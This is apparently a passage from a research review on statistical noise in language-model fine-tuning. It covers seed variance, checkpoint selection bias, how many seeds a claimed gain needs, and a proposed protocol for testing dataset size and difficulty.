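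| Step | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4 | 7.5 | 20.4 |
| 20 | 15.8 | 6.3 | 24.2 |
| 30 | 15.8 | 8.8 | 24.2 |
| 40 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 23.3 |
| 50 | 16.7 | 7.5 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 20.0 |
| Standard deviation across checkpoints | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Largest standard deviation expected from sampled answers | 2.2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

None of the three models shows a clear trend. The 3-billion-parameter model got 18 of its 240 answers right at step 10 and 13 at step 60. The 1.5-billion-parameter model would look successful if training had stopped at step 50 but disappointing if it had stopped at step 40.

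Random variation in the sampled answers could explain most of these swings, but the choice of questions cannot, because every test used the same 30. The figures in the last row assume that all 30 questions are equally hard for the model, which gives the largest possible sampling noise. AIME questions differ widely in difficulty, so the true noise is probably smaller and some of the movement is real. Testing each checkpoint twice would separate noise from real change, since only the sampled answers could make a checkpoint's two scores differ.

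Scores also vary on larger tests. One of Li, Chen and Lu's GSM8K runs lost 3.3 points in 150 updates while the difficulty of its training problems stayed the same.

Researchers who report the best checkpoint turn this noise into an apparent gain. If six checkpoints were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the highest score would average about 3 points above their true accuracy. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), a study of RL for competitive programming, instead averages the last four checkpoints when comparing final results. This smooths variation within a run, but it doesn't correct for a run that went wrong early, because all four checkpoints will usually be poor.

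### What a seed changes in reinforcement learning

*WinDOM* (2026), which trains small models to find the right element on a computer screen, reports three GRPO runs of a 4-billion-parameter model with different random seeds. The seed determined which 8,000 training prompts were drawn from a larger pool, their order, and the random sampling of rollouts. All three runs started from identical weights, and the tests used each model's most probable answers, so any difference came from training. The best and worst runs differed by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 points on three tests.

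In the largest comparison, Zheng and colleagues trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters with three versions of the reward, which differed in how strictly they tested a program's speed, and ran each version with three seeds. After 6,000 steps, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most about 0.5 points for the larger model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for the smaller one.

| RL runs | Model | Accuracy measured on | Seeds | Spread in points |
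|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 32 billion | Programming problems | 3 per reward | Standard deviation up to 0.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 billion | Programming problems | 3 per reward | Standard deviation 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *QLPO* (2026) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Average of five benchmarks | 3 | Standard deviation 0.5 |
| *QLPO* | Qwen2.5-3B | Average of five benchmarks | 3 | Standard deviation 0.7 |
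| Mahrooghi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5,000 mathematics problems | 4 | Standard deviation 0.6 |
| WinDOM | 4 billion | Three screen-reading tests | 3 | Range 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Jerge and colleagues | 7 billion | 601 geometry questions | 2 | Range 1.6 |
| Jerge and colleagues | 7 billion | Average of five benchmarks | 2 | Range 0.2 |

The *QLPO*, Mahrooghi and Jerge figures are for plain GRPO. Zheng and colleagues trained with a version of Dr. GRPO, and WinDOM repeated its best configuration.

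The last two rows describe the same pair of models, whose scores differ by 1.6 points on 601 questions and by 0.2 on 10,038. Part of what looks like seed variation therefore comes from the finite test set. Two equally good runs can get different questions right, and on a short test those differences don't cancel out. If they disagree on a fifth of the questions, their scores will typically differ by 1.8 points on the shorter test and by 0.4 on the longer one. The measured gaps are no larger than these.

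The same effect appears in Zheng and colleagues' results. Accuracy on the whole benchmark was stable, but on its 123 hard problems, the share of the 32-billion-parameter model's programs that were wrong had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points under the strictest reward.

Other measures can vary more than accuracy. *QLPO* proposes a method for shortening a model's answers. In its experiments, average answer length after plain GRPO had a standard deviation across seeds of about 12% of the mean.

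Random seeds were a problem in reinforcement learning long before language models. Henderson and colleagues (2018) and Agarwal and colleagues (2021) documented how much the choice of seed can change results for agents that play games or control simulated robots.

### Larger spreads in supervised fine-tuning

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek using supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate written answers and receives no reward. They saw almost no gain in accuracy, attributed this to their training data and built five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the initial values of the LoRA adapter and the order of the data.

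| Seed | Average accuracy | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The standard deviation between seeds is 4.4 points and the range is 7.7, larger than any effect of data or recipe that the researchers had measured in single runs. They estimate that the training variation is roughly twice the sampling error, which is ±3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions. They seem to be comparing the full range of 7.7 with a 95% margin of error. If so, the standard error of the test is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between seeds is about two and a half times as large.

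Two of the three runs had similar results and the third did far worse, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. The low run often left out the answer line that the checker reads, and its logic score collapsed. All three runs reasoned in Greek, with median reasoning lengths of 132 to 152 words, so the seed hardly affected the behaviour the training targeted.

Three runs are too few to reliably estimate how often such failures occur. If one run in ten fails, all three will succeed 73% of the time, and the recipe will look stable.

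The model in this experiment is also unusual because it uses about 4 billion of its 36 billion parameters for each token, sending the token through a few of its many sub-networks. Kirouane and Petrocheilos leave open whether this routing amplifies the differences between seeds.

Results from an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model can vary as much. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents collect training data over five rounds and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on it with supervised LoRA. Across three seeds, most standard deviations were between one and three points, and the largest were 5.6 in mathematics and 6.9 in programming. Some of this variation may come from the data rather than the training, since the same agent often chose different datasets when rerun on the same base model.

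The variation between seeds also depends on the fine-tuning recipe. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two recipes on the same trivia questions. One scored 52.2, 52.2 and 52.0% with three seeds, a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The other ranged from 66.5 to 69.9% over four seeds, a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

The evidence is too limited to conclude that RL fine-tuning is steadier than supervised fine-tuning. The RL studies mostly averaged over large tests or several benchmarks, and at least three of them repeated only the configurations their researchers considered best, most representative or most important. None of them measured the spread for a LoRA adapter trained on a few hundred problems, the setting Bauer and colleagues used. The spread measured for one recipe is at best a rough guide to the spread for another.

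### Do small models and small datasets vary more?

Some evidence suggests that results vary more with small models. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, the 7-billion-parameter model's results had about twice the spread of the 32-billion-parameter model's. They attribute this to smaller models being more sensitive to initialization, but that is doubtful because all runs at each size started from the same checkpoint. A more likely reason is that a weaker model produces fewer informative groups, so each update depends more on a few lucky answers, but their experiment did not test this.

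Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of models whose pretraining differed only in the random seed. The predictions first converged and then moved apart. Later in training, the predictions of larger models converged again, but those of smaller models never did. The researchers suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn stable predictions. However, they measured differences between predicted probabilities, and two models can differ in those and still score the same on a test.

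The figures from RL fine-tuning don't show whether the spread between runs depends on model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the table had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, within the range of 0.5 to 1.0 for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, and the models also differ in family, recipe and test. A standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about half the estimate to six times it. For the Greek model, the interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The 0.5 and 0.7 points in *QLPO* are therefore compatible with equal spreads, or with a larger spread for the larger model.

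There is a clearer reason to expect more variation with small datasets, but less direct evidence of it. With a fixed step budget, a run on 100 problems samples as many answers as a run on 500, so the noise from sampling rollouts need not be larger. But the result depends more on which problems the trainer picked. One bad problem would hardly matter in a set of 500, but when Li, Huang and colleagues trained on single problems, six of the seven they tried nearly doubled the model's accuracy and one lowered it.

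Changing the seed while keeping the same 100 problems doesn't show how much results depend on which problems were drawn. To compare sets of 100 and 500 problems, a researcher has to draw new problems for each run as well as change the seed.

The only repeated runs that compare training sets of different sizes come from pretraining. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) trained versions of a 42-million-parameter Spanish cybersecurity model on different collections of text, with four seeds each. On one benchmark, the standard deviation across seeds was 29% of the mean for the version with the smaller collection of conversational text and under 2% for two others. The collections also differed in content, and the same version was fairly stable on another benchmark. No group has yet tested this directly for RL fine-tuning by repeating each combination of model size and dataset size with several seeds and freshly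 drawn problems.

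## How can a real trend be told from chance?

A difference between two training recipes is probably real if it is several times larger than its standard error, which depends on how many runs there are and how much they vary. Establishing a trend across dataset sizes also requires testing enough sizes to show its shape and fixing the rule for choosing checkpoints in advance. Bauer and colleagues ran each setting once, and Li, Chen and Lu ran each three times. Recalculating their results shows what can be concluded from one or three runs per setting.

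### How many seeds a difference needs

Suppose a researcher trains two recipes with n seeds each and compares their average accuracies. To detect a true difference of d points, each recipe needs about

n = 2s²(z_a + z_b)² / d²

Here s is the seed-to-seed standard deviation, z_a sets how often chance alone may pass as a real difference, and z_b sets how often the experiment detects a difference that exists. The usual choices are 5% significance (z_a = 1.96) and 80% power (z_b = 0.84), which give (z_a + z_b)² = 7.84. Detecting a 2-point gain then takes 2 × 25 × 7.84 / 4 = 98 seeds per recipe if s is 5 points, and 4 seeds if s is 1 point.

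| True difference | s = 1 point | s = 2 points | s = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 63 | 392 |
| 2 points | 4 | 16 | 98 |
| 3 points | 2 | 7 | 44 |
| 5 points | 1 | 3 | 16 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many seeds. The smallest numbers in the table are one or two seeds too low, because the formula assumes that the researcher knows s. With four seeds per recipe and s = 1, the chance of detecting a 2-point gain is about 65%. Reaching 80% takes five or six seeds per recipe.

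Using too few seeds also exaggerates the gains that pass the test. With three seeds per recipe and s = 5, a difference is significant only if it exceeds about 8 points. If the true gain is 2 points, any significant result will overstate it at least fourfold.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, applies the formula to a measured spread of about 5 points. At that spread, confirming a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain about 99. Verma concludes that most small gains reported for RL would fail this test, including most of those in the guide's own experiments, and advises stating the number of seeds with every gain and not reporting gains smaller than those seeds can detect. The conclusion depends heavily on the spread, though. Most measured spreads for RL fine-tuning are between 0.5 and 1 point, and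 at 1 point a handful of seeds can confirm a 2-point gain.

Verma warns that the formula should include only the spread between independent training runs, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the error from a finite test set.

### Making each seed count for more

Reducing s can take less compute than adding seeds. In Verma's example, storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format instead of a 16-bit one cut the spread to about a third, and the seeds needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7. But this is weak evidence for the 4-bit format. The guide later gives the spreads as 2.9 points for 4-bit and 8.5 for 16-bit, each measured from four seeds on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. If the true spreads were equal, the measured ones would still differ that much about one time in ten. The four seeds also seem to be repeated tests of one trained model, which is the wrong spread to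 use by the guide's own rule.

Testing each run more often helps only a little if the runs differ from one another. *Memory or a Clock* (2026) compares two game-playing agents, one with a memory and one without. Detecting a 5-point gap between them took 43 seeds with one test per run, and 36 after three re-tests of each run. Those figures imply that more than 30 seeds would be needed no matter how often each run was tested.

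Pairing the runs can help more. Both recipes get the same seed, the same starting weights and, where possible, the same training problems, and the researcher analyses the difference within each pair:

n = s_d²(z_a + z_b)² / d²

Here s_d is the standard deviation of the paired differences. If the paired runs have a correlation of r, then s_d² = 2s²(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of seeds needed, while a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged.

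All of these calculations need an estimate of s, and a few runs give a poor one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated s at 4.4 points from three seeds. Using the formula at 90% power, they found that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. But the 95% interval for s runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the larger effect could require anywhere from 3 seeds to about 400.

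### The puzzle results with error bars

Bauer and colleagues give no standard errors, but their accuracies and test sizes are enough to calculate them. If two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ on a test of n questions, then

standard error of the difference = √(a₁(1 − a₁)/n + a₂(1 − a₂)/n)

The table applies this to the comparisons behind their main claims, all on tests of 200 questions.

| Comparison | Difference | Standard error | Ratio |
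|---|---|---|---|
| Counting: 100 mixed over 100 easy | 22.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Counting: 100 mixed over 500 mixed | 8.7 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Spatial: 200 easy over 100 easy | 6.8 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| Spatial: 200 easy over 500 easy | 3.6 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| Spatial: 100 mixed over 500 easy | 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.7 |

Chance produces a ratio above 2 about one time in 20. Only the first comparison has a ratio that high. The decline in counting from 100 to 500 mixed problems comes close, and chance could easily explain the bottom two comparisons.

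The errors are too large in one respect, because both models in each comparison answered the same questions, which usually makes the difference more certain than the formula suggests. If the 100-problem and 500-problem counting models disagreed on 30% of the questions, the standard error of the 8.7-point gap would be 3.8 points instead of 4.9. The paper doesn't give the answers to individual questions, so the true figure is unknown.

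The standard errors also leave out variation between seeds. With one run per setting, a standard deviation of s between seeds adds 2s² to the squared standard error of the gap between two settings. If s is 1 point, the standard error of the 8.7-point gap grows only from 4.9 to 5.1 points. If s is 5 points, it grows to 8.6, about as large as the gap.

The 22.3-point gap is too large for ordinary variation, but it comes from the run that collapsed during training. If one run in 20 collapses regardless of its data, there is a 60% chance that at least one of 18 runs will collapse. A single collapse is therefore weak evidence that 100 easy problems are too few. Showing that small easy sets collapse more often than small mixed ones would take many runs, because each run shows only whether it collapsed. *Memory or a Clock* estimated that detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that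 learn a task takes 93 seeds, and that detecting a 5-point difference takes 369.

Without that comparison, eight easy-against-mixed comparisons remain. Their squared ratios of difference to standard error average 1.09, and chance alone would give an average of 1. Together, the eight differences are therefore about as large as they would be if the training mix had no effect. The shared questions complicate this too, because the true error may be smaller than the estimate, which would leave some room for a real effect or for differences between seeds.

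### Why three sizes can't establish a peak

In spatial reasoning, models trained only on easy problems scored 49.9% with 100 problems, 56.7% with 200 and 53.1% with 500. Bauer and colleagues read this as a possible "inverted U", in which accuracy rises with dataset size and then falls. They suggest the same shape might appear in counting with more training.

If dataset size made no difference, the scores at three dataset sizes would be equally likely to come out in any of six orders. The middle size is highest in two of them, so a peak would appear a third of the time. A dip would also appear a third of the time, and a steady rise and a steady fall a sixth of the time each.

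| Shape over 100, 200 and 500 problems | Expected among six curves by chance | Observed | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises twice | 1 | 2 | Counting easy, graphs mixed |
| Falls twice | 1 | 1 | Counting mixed |
| Peaks in the middle | 2 | 1 | Spatial easy |
| Dips in the middle | 2 | 2 | Graphs easy, spatial mixed |

The paper's six curves are close to what chance would produce. By chance alone, six such curves would include at least one peak 91% of the time and two or more steady rises 26% of the time.

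Adding the untrained model as a fourth point, at size zero, makes an inverted U even easier to find by chance. Training nearly always beats no training, so the curve starts with a rise. It then ends below its peak unless the largest of the three training sets scores highest, and by chance alone one of the smaller sets would score highest two times in three.

Fitting a parabola to three scores also gives no estimate of the noise, because the curve passes exactly through all three whether the peak is real or due to chance.

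Bauer and colleagues argue that their single runs are informative because the same trends recur across 18 configurations. Recurrence can be good evidence if the researcher says in advance what should recur and then counts every case. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that one effect of their training recipe, 6.9 points, was smaller than the 7.7-point range between their seeds. They still considered it real because it held across 15 separately trained models, and because a permutation test gave a probability of 0.0008. That test shuffles the recipe labels to see how often chance produces such a gap. In the puzzle experiments, mixed sets did better in only four of the nine comparisons, so there is no sign of a recurring advantage.

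### Three seeds, compared in pairs

Li and colleagues ran every schedule with the same three seeds, so the results can be paired by seed. The table shows how many points the staged curriculum gained over two alternatives on GSM8K. The t statistic is the mean difference divided by its standard error, and p is the probability that chance alone would produce a t statistic at least as large in either direction.

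| Staged curriculum minus | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | 95% interval | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.99 | 1.21 | 2.20 | 1.47 | −0.1 to 3.1 | 3.9 | 0.06 |
| Sorted once, easy to hard | 0.23 | 0.38 | 1.44 | 0.68 | −1.0 to 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The staged curriculum won with all three seeds, but that alone is weak evidence. If two schedules were equally good, one or the other would still win all three times in a quarter of such experiments. The lead over standard GRPO is probably real. The lead over a single sort is too small and uneven to rely on, and most of it comes from the third seed.

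If the spreads in the table are accurate, a fourth seed would probably have been enough to confirm the lead over standard GRPO, but confirming the lead over the sorted curriculum would take about ten seeds.

The fall in accuracy after the move to the hardest band looks less likely to be chance. Accuracy dropped by 2.05, 1.31 and 2.21 points over the next 100 updates (t about 6.7, p about 0.02). But accuracy also fell in the runs that stayed at medium difficulty, by 2.42, 0.08 and 0.45 points in the 100 updates after their best score. The staged runs lost 0.9 points more on average, a difference that chance could easily produce with only three seeds (p about 0.3). The drop is therefore weak evidence that harder problems reduce accuracy.

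Three seeds can be enough when the effect is large. *MLToolBench* (2026) trains agents for machine-learning development and compares its method with RL that rewards only the outcome. The outcome-only runs succeeded on 47.9% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point across three seeds. The new method did 20.8 points better on familiar task types and 5.0 points better on unfamiliar ones, and its worst seed beat the outcome-only method's best seed on both. The researchers scored the final checkpoint of every run, so they could not have picked a lucky checkpoint.

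### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

A run's highest score usually comes from a checkpoint that benefited from noise, so reporting it overstates the model's accuracy. The bias grows with the number of checkpoints. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this bias for researchers who try several versions of a system and report the best one's score on the same data they used to choose it. The reported score was 1.5 points too high with 3 versions and 4.0 points too high with 50. When two systems were equally good, the one with more versions to choose from scored higher in 71 to 88% of trials.

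Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether selecting a checkpoint beats keeping the final one in 75 supervised fine-tuning runs. They picked each run's best checkpoint using half of the test questions. It beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 points on those questions but by only 0.05 on the other half. Choosing the checkpoint on about 300 separate validation questions gained 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. None of the selection rules they tested clearly beat keeping the final checkpoint, though the intervals don't rule out a small gain.

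The effect is at least as large in RL fine-tuning. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), which proposes a way to branch a model's answers during training, recalculated its results for 24 runs under different rules for choosing checkpoints. Taking the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark added 1.98 points to the baselines' scores and 1.71 to the new method's, compared with scoring every run at the same step. The largest leads remained when the rule changed, but several leads of less than a point reversed.

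Li and colleagues published the full test scores of their medium-difficulty runs, so the bias from picking the best checkpoint can be estimated there too. The untrained model scored 61.4%. The best checkpoints averaged 64.5%, a gain of 3.1 points, while the last ones averaged 63.0%, a gain of 1.6. Reporting the best checkpoint instead of the last nearly doubled the apparent benefit of training.

The team chose the staged curriculum's checkpoints without using the test set. These scored 1.4 points higher than the medium-difficulty runs' best checkpoints and 2.9 points higher than their last checkpoints. If the team had used the same selection rule for both, the lead would probably have been between those two figures.

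Reporting each run's best checkpoint can also create a false trend with dataset size. Suppose every run visits each problem the same number of times, so runs on larger sets last longer, and the researcher tests every 50 steps. A short run might have one checkpoint and the longest 40. If all checkpoints were equally good and their scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 40 would look about 2 points better than the single one. Accuracy would appear to rise with the number of problems even if size had no effect.

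### A protocol for testing size and difficulty together

The following design would test whether training on more problems helps a small model, and whether the effect depends on the problems' difficulty. It uses generated puzzles because a generator can supply as many training and test problems as the experiment needs.

The first step is to train one mid-sized setting, such as 256 mixed problems, with five seeds and nothing else changed. These runs give an estimate of s and, through the formula, the smallest difference worth looking for. Kirouane and Petrocheilos advise running this check before any other comparison. They ran it late, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

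The next step is to train on each of two mixes, easy-only and mixed, at six sizes that double from 64 to 2,048 problems. Doubling suits training-set size because the effect of adding problems tends to shrink as the set grows. Each seed gets a new set of 2,048 problems for each mix, and the smaller sets are taken from it with the same proportions of difficulty. Variation between seeds then also reflects which problems were drawn, while the sets within one seed differ as little as possible apart from their size.

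Each training-set size needs to be compared with the others at equal steps and at equal reuse of each problem. A single run per size can provide both results if the learning rate stays constant. With 8 problems per step, a run on N problems has used each one 8 times by step N, so its checkpoint at that step gives the equal-reuse result. Its checkpoint at step 1,024 gives the equal-step result.

| Problems (N) | Equal reuse: step with 8 visits per problem | Equal steps: visits per problem at step 1,024 |
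|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 128 |
| 128 | 128 | 64 |
| 256 | 256 | 32 |
| 512 | 512 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 8 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 4 |

Only the largest set has to train beyond step 1,024. Bauer and colleagues used a schedule that lowers the learning rate towards the end of each run, so a checkpoint from the middle of one of their runs can't stand in for the end of a shorter run.

If accuracy rises with training-set size when each problem is reused equally often, but stays flat when the number of training steps is the same, the extra steps explain the rise. If accuracy also rises at equal steps, the variety of problems matters. If it falls at equal steps, the larger sets may need more training, and continuing the run on 2,048 problems can test this.

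Experimenters should score only the checkpoints in the table, and should decide this before training starts. If a run collapses, they should keep its score and report the number of collapses for each setting.

One way to tell a real trend from chance is to test every model on the same 2,000 new questions, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones, and save each answer. If two models disagree on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1 percentage point, compared with about 3.2 points on 200 questions.

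Choosing the main measure and the main comparison in advance also helps to tell a real trend from chance. Verma compares four training methods, of which one had the best validation accuracy at step 40 and another had the highest training reward over 100 steps. A researcher who picks the measure after seeing the results can report either method as the best. Twelve settings allow 66 pairwise comparisons, of which about three would look significant by chance.

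The main analysis should therefore fit one curve per mix to all the runs:

accuracy = a + bx + cx²

Here x is the number of doublings from the middle of the size range, b is the average change per doubling and c measures how much the curve bends. A negative c with an interval that excludes zero is evidence that the curve bends downwards. The curve is an inverted U only if its highest point also lies inside the range of sizes. Otherwise accuracy is levelling off.

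With five seeds per setting and s = 1, this design would usually detect a slope of 0.3 points per doubling, or a symmetrical peak 1.3 points above the two ends. With s = 5, those figures rise to 1.5 and 6.4 points. The intervals should treat runs, not individual questions, as the repeated unit, because all 2,000 answers from a run share the same chance effects of training.

### What to cut when compute is short

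The full design has 60 runs and 71,680 steps. It would take about 860 hours on four GPUs, or 3,400 GPU-hours, assuming 12 hours per 1,000 steps, which is roughly the upper end of what Bauer and colleagues report. Their 18 runs took between 90 and 216 hours in total.

The number of puzzle families and models should be cut first, because repeated seeds on one family can distinguish a trend from chance in that family, while a single seed on each of three families may not do so for any of them. The second cut should be the extra 1,024 steps on the largest set, which would remove one equal-reuse point. The third should be from six sizes to four over the same range, for example 64, 200, 650 and 2,048.

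A researcher who has to reduce the number of runs should cut seeds last and keep at least three per setting. Three seeds in a single setting give a very poor estimate of s, the standard deviation between seeds, but three in each of 12 settings can be pooled. If all settings vary about equally, the 95% interval for s then runs from about 0.8 to 1.4 times the estimate. Results from small training sets may vary more, so the researcher should compare the spreads before pooling.

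Using fewer test questions saves little compute. Testing on 2,000 questions requires generating 2,000 answers, while a training run of 1,024 steps, with 8 problems per step and 8 answers per problem, generates about 65,500.

A researcher limited to 18 runs could use them on one puzzle family, with two mixes, three sizes and three seeds. Each mix would then have nine runs, enough to detect an average difference between the mixes of about 1.3 times s. The experiment could reliably detect a peak at the middle size only if it were at least about 2 times s above the average of the other two sizes.
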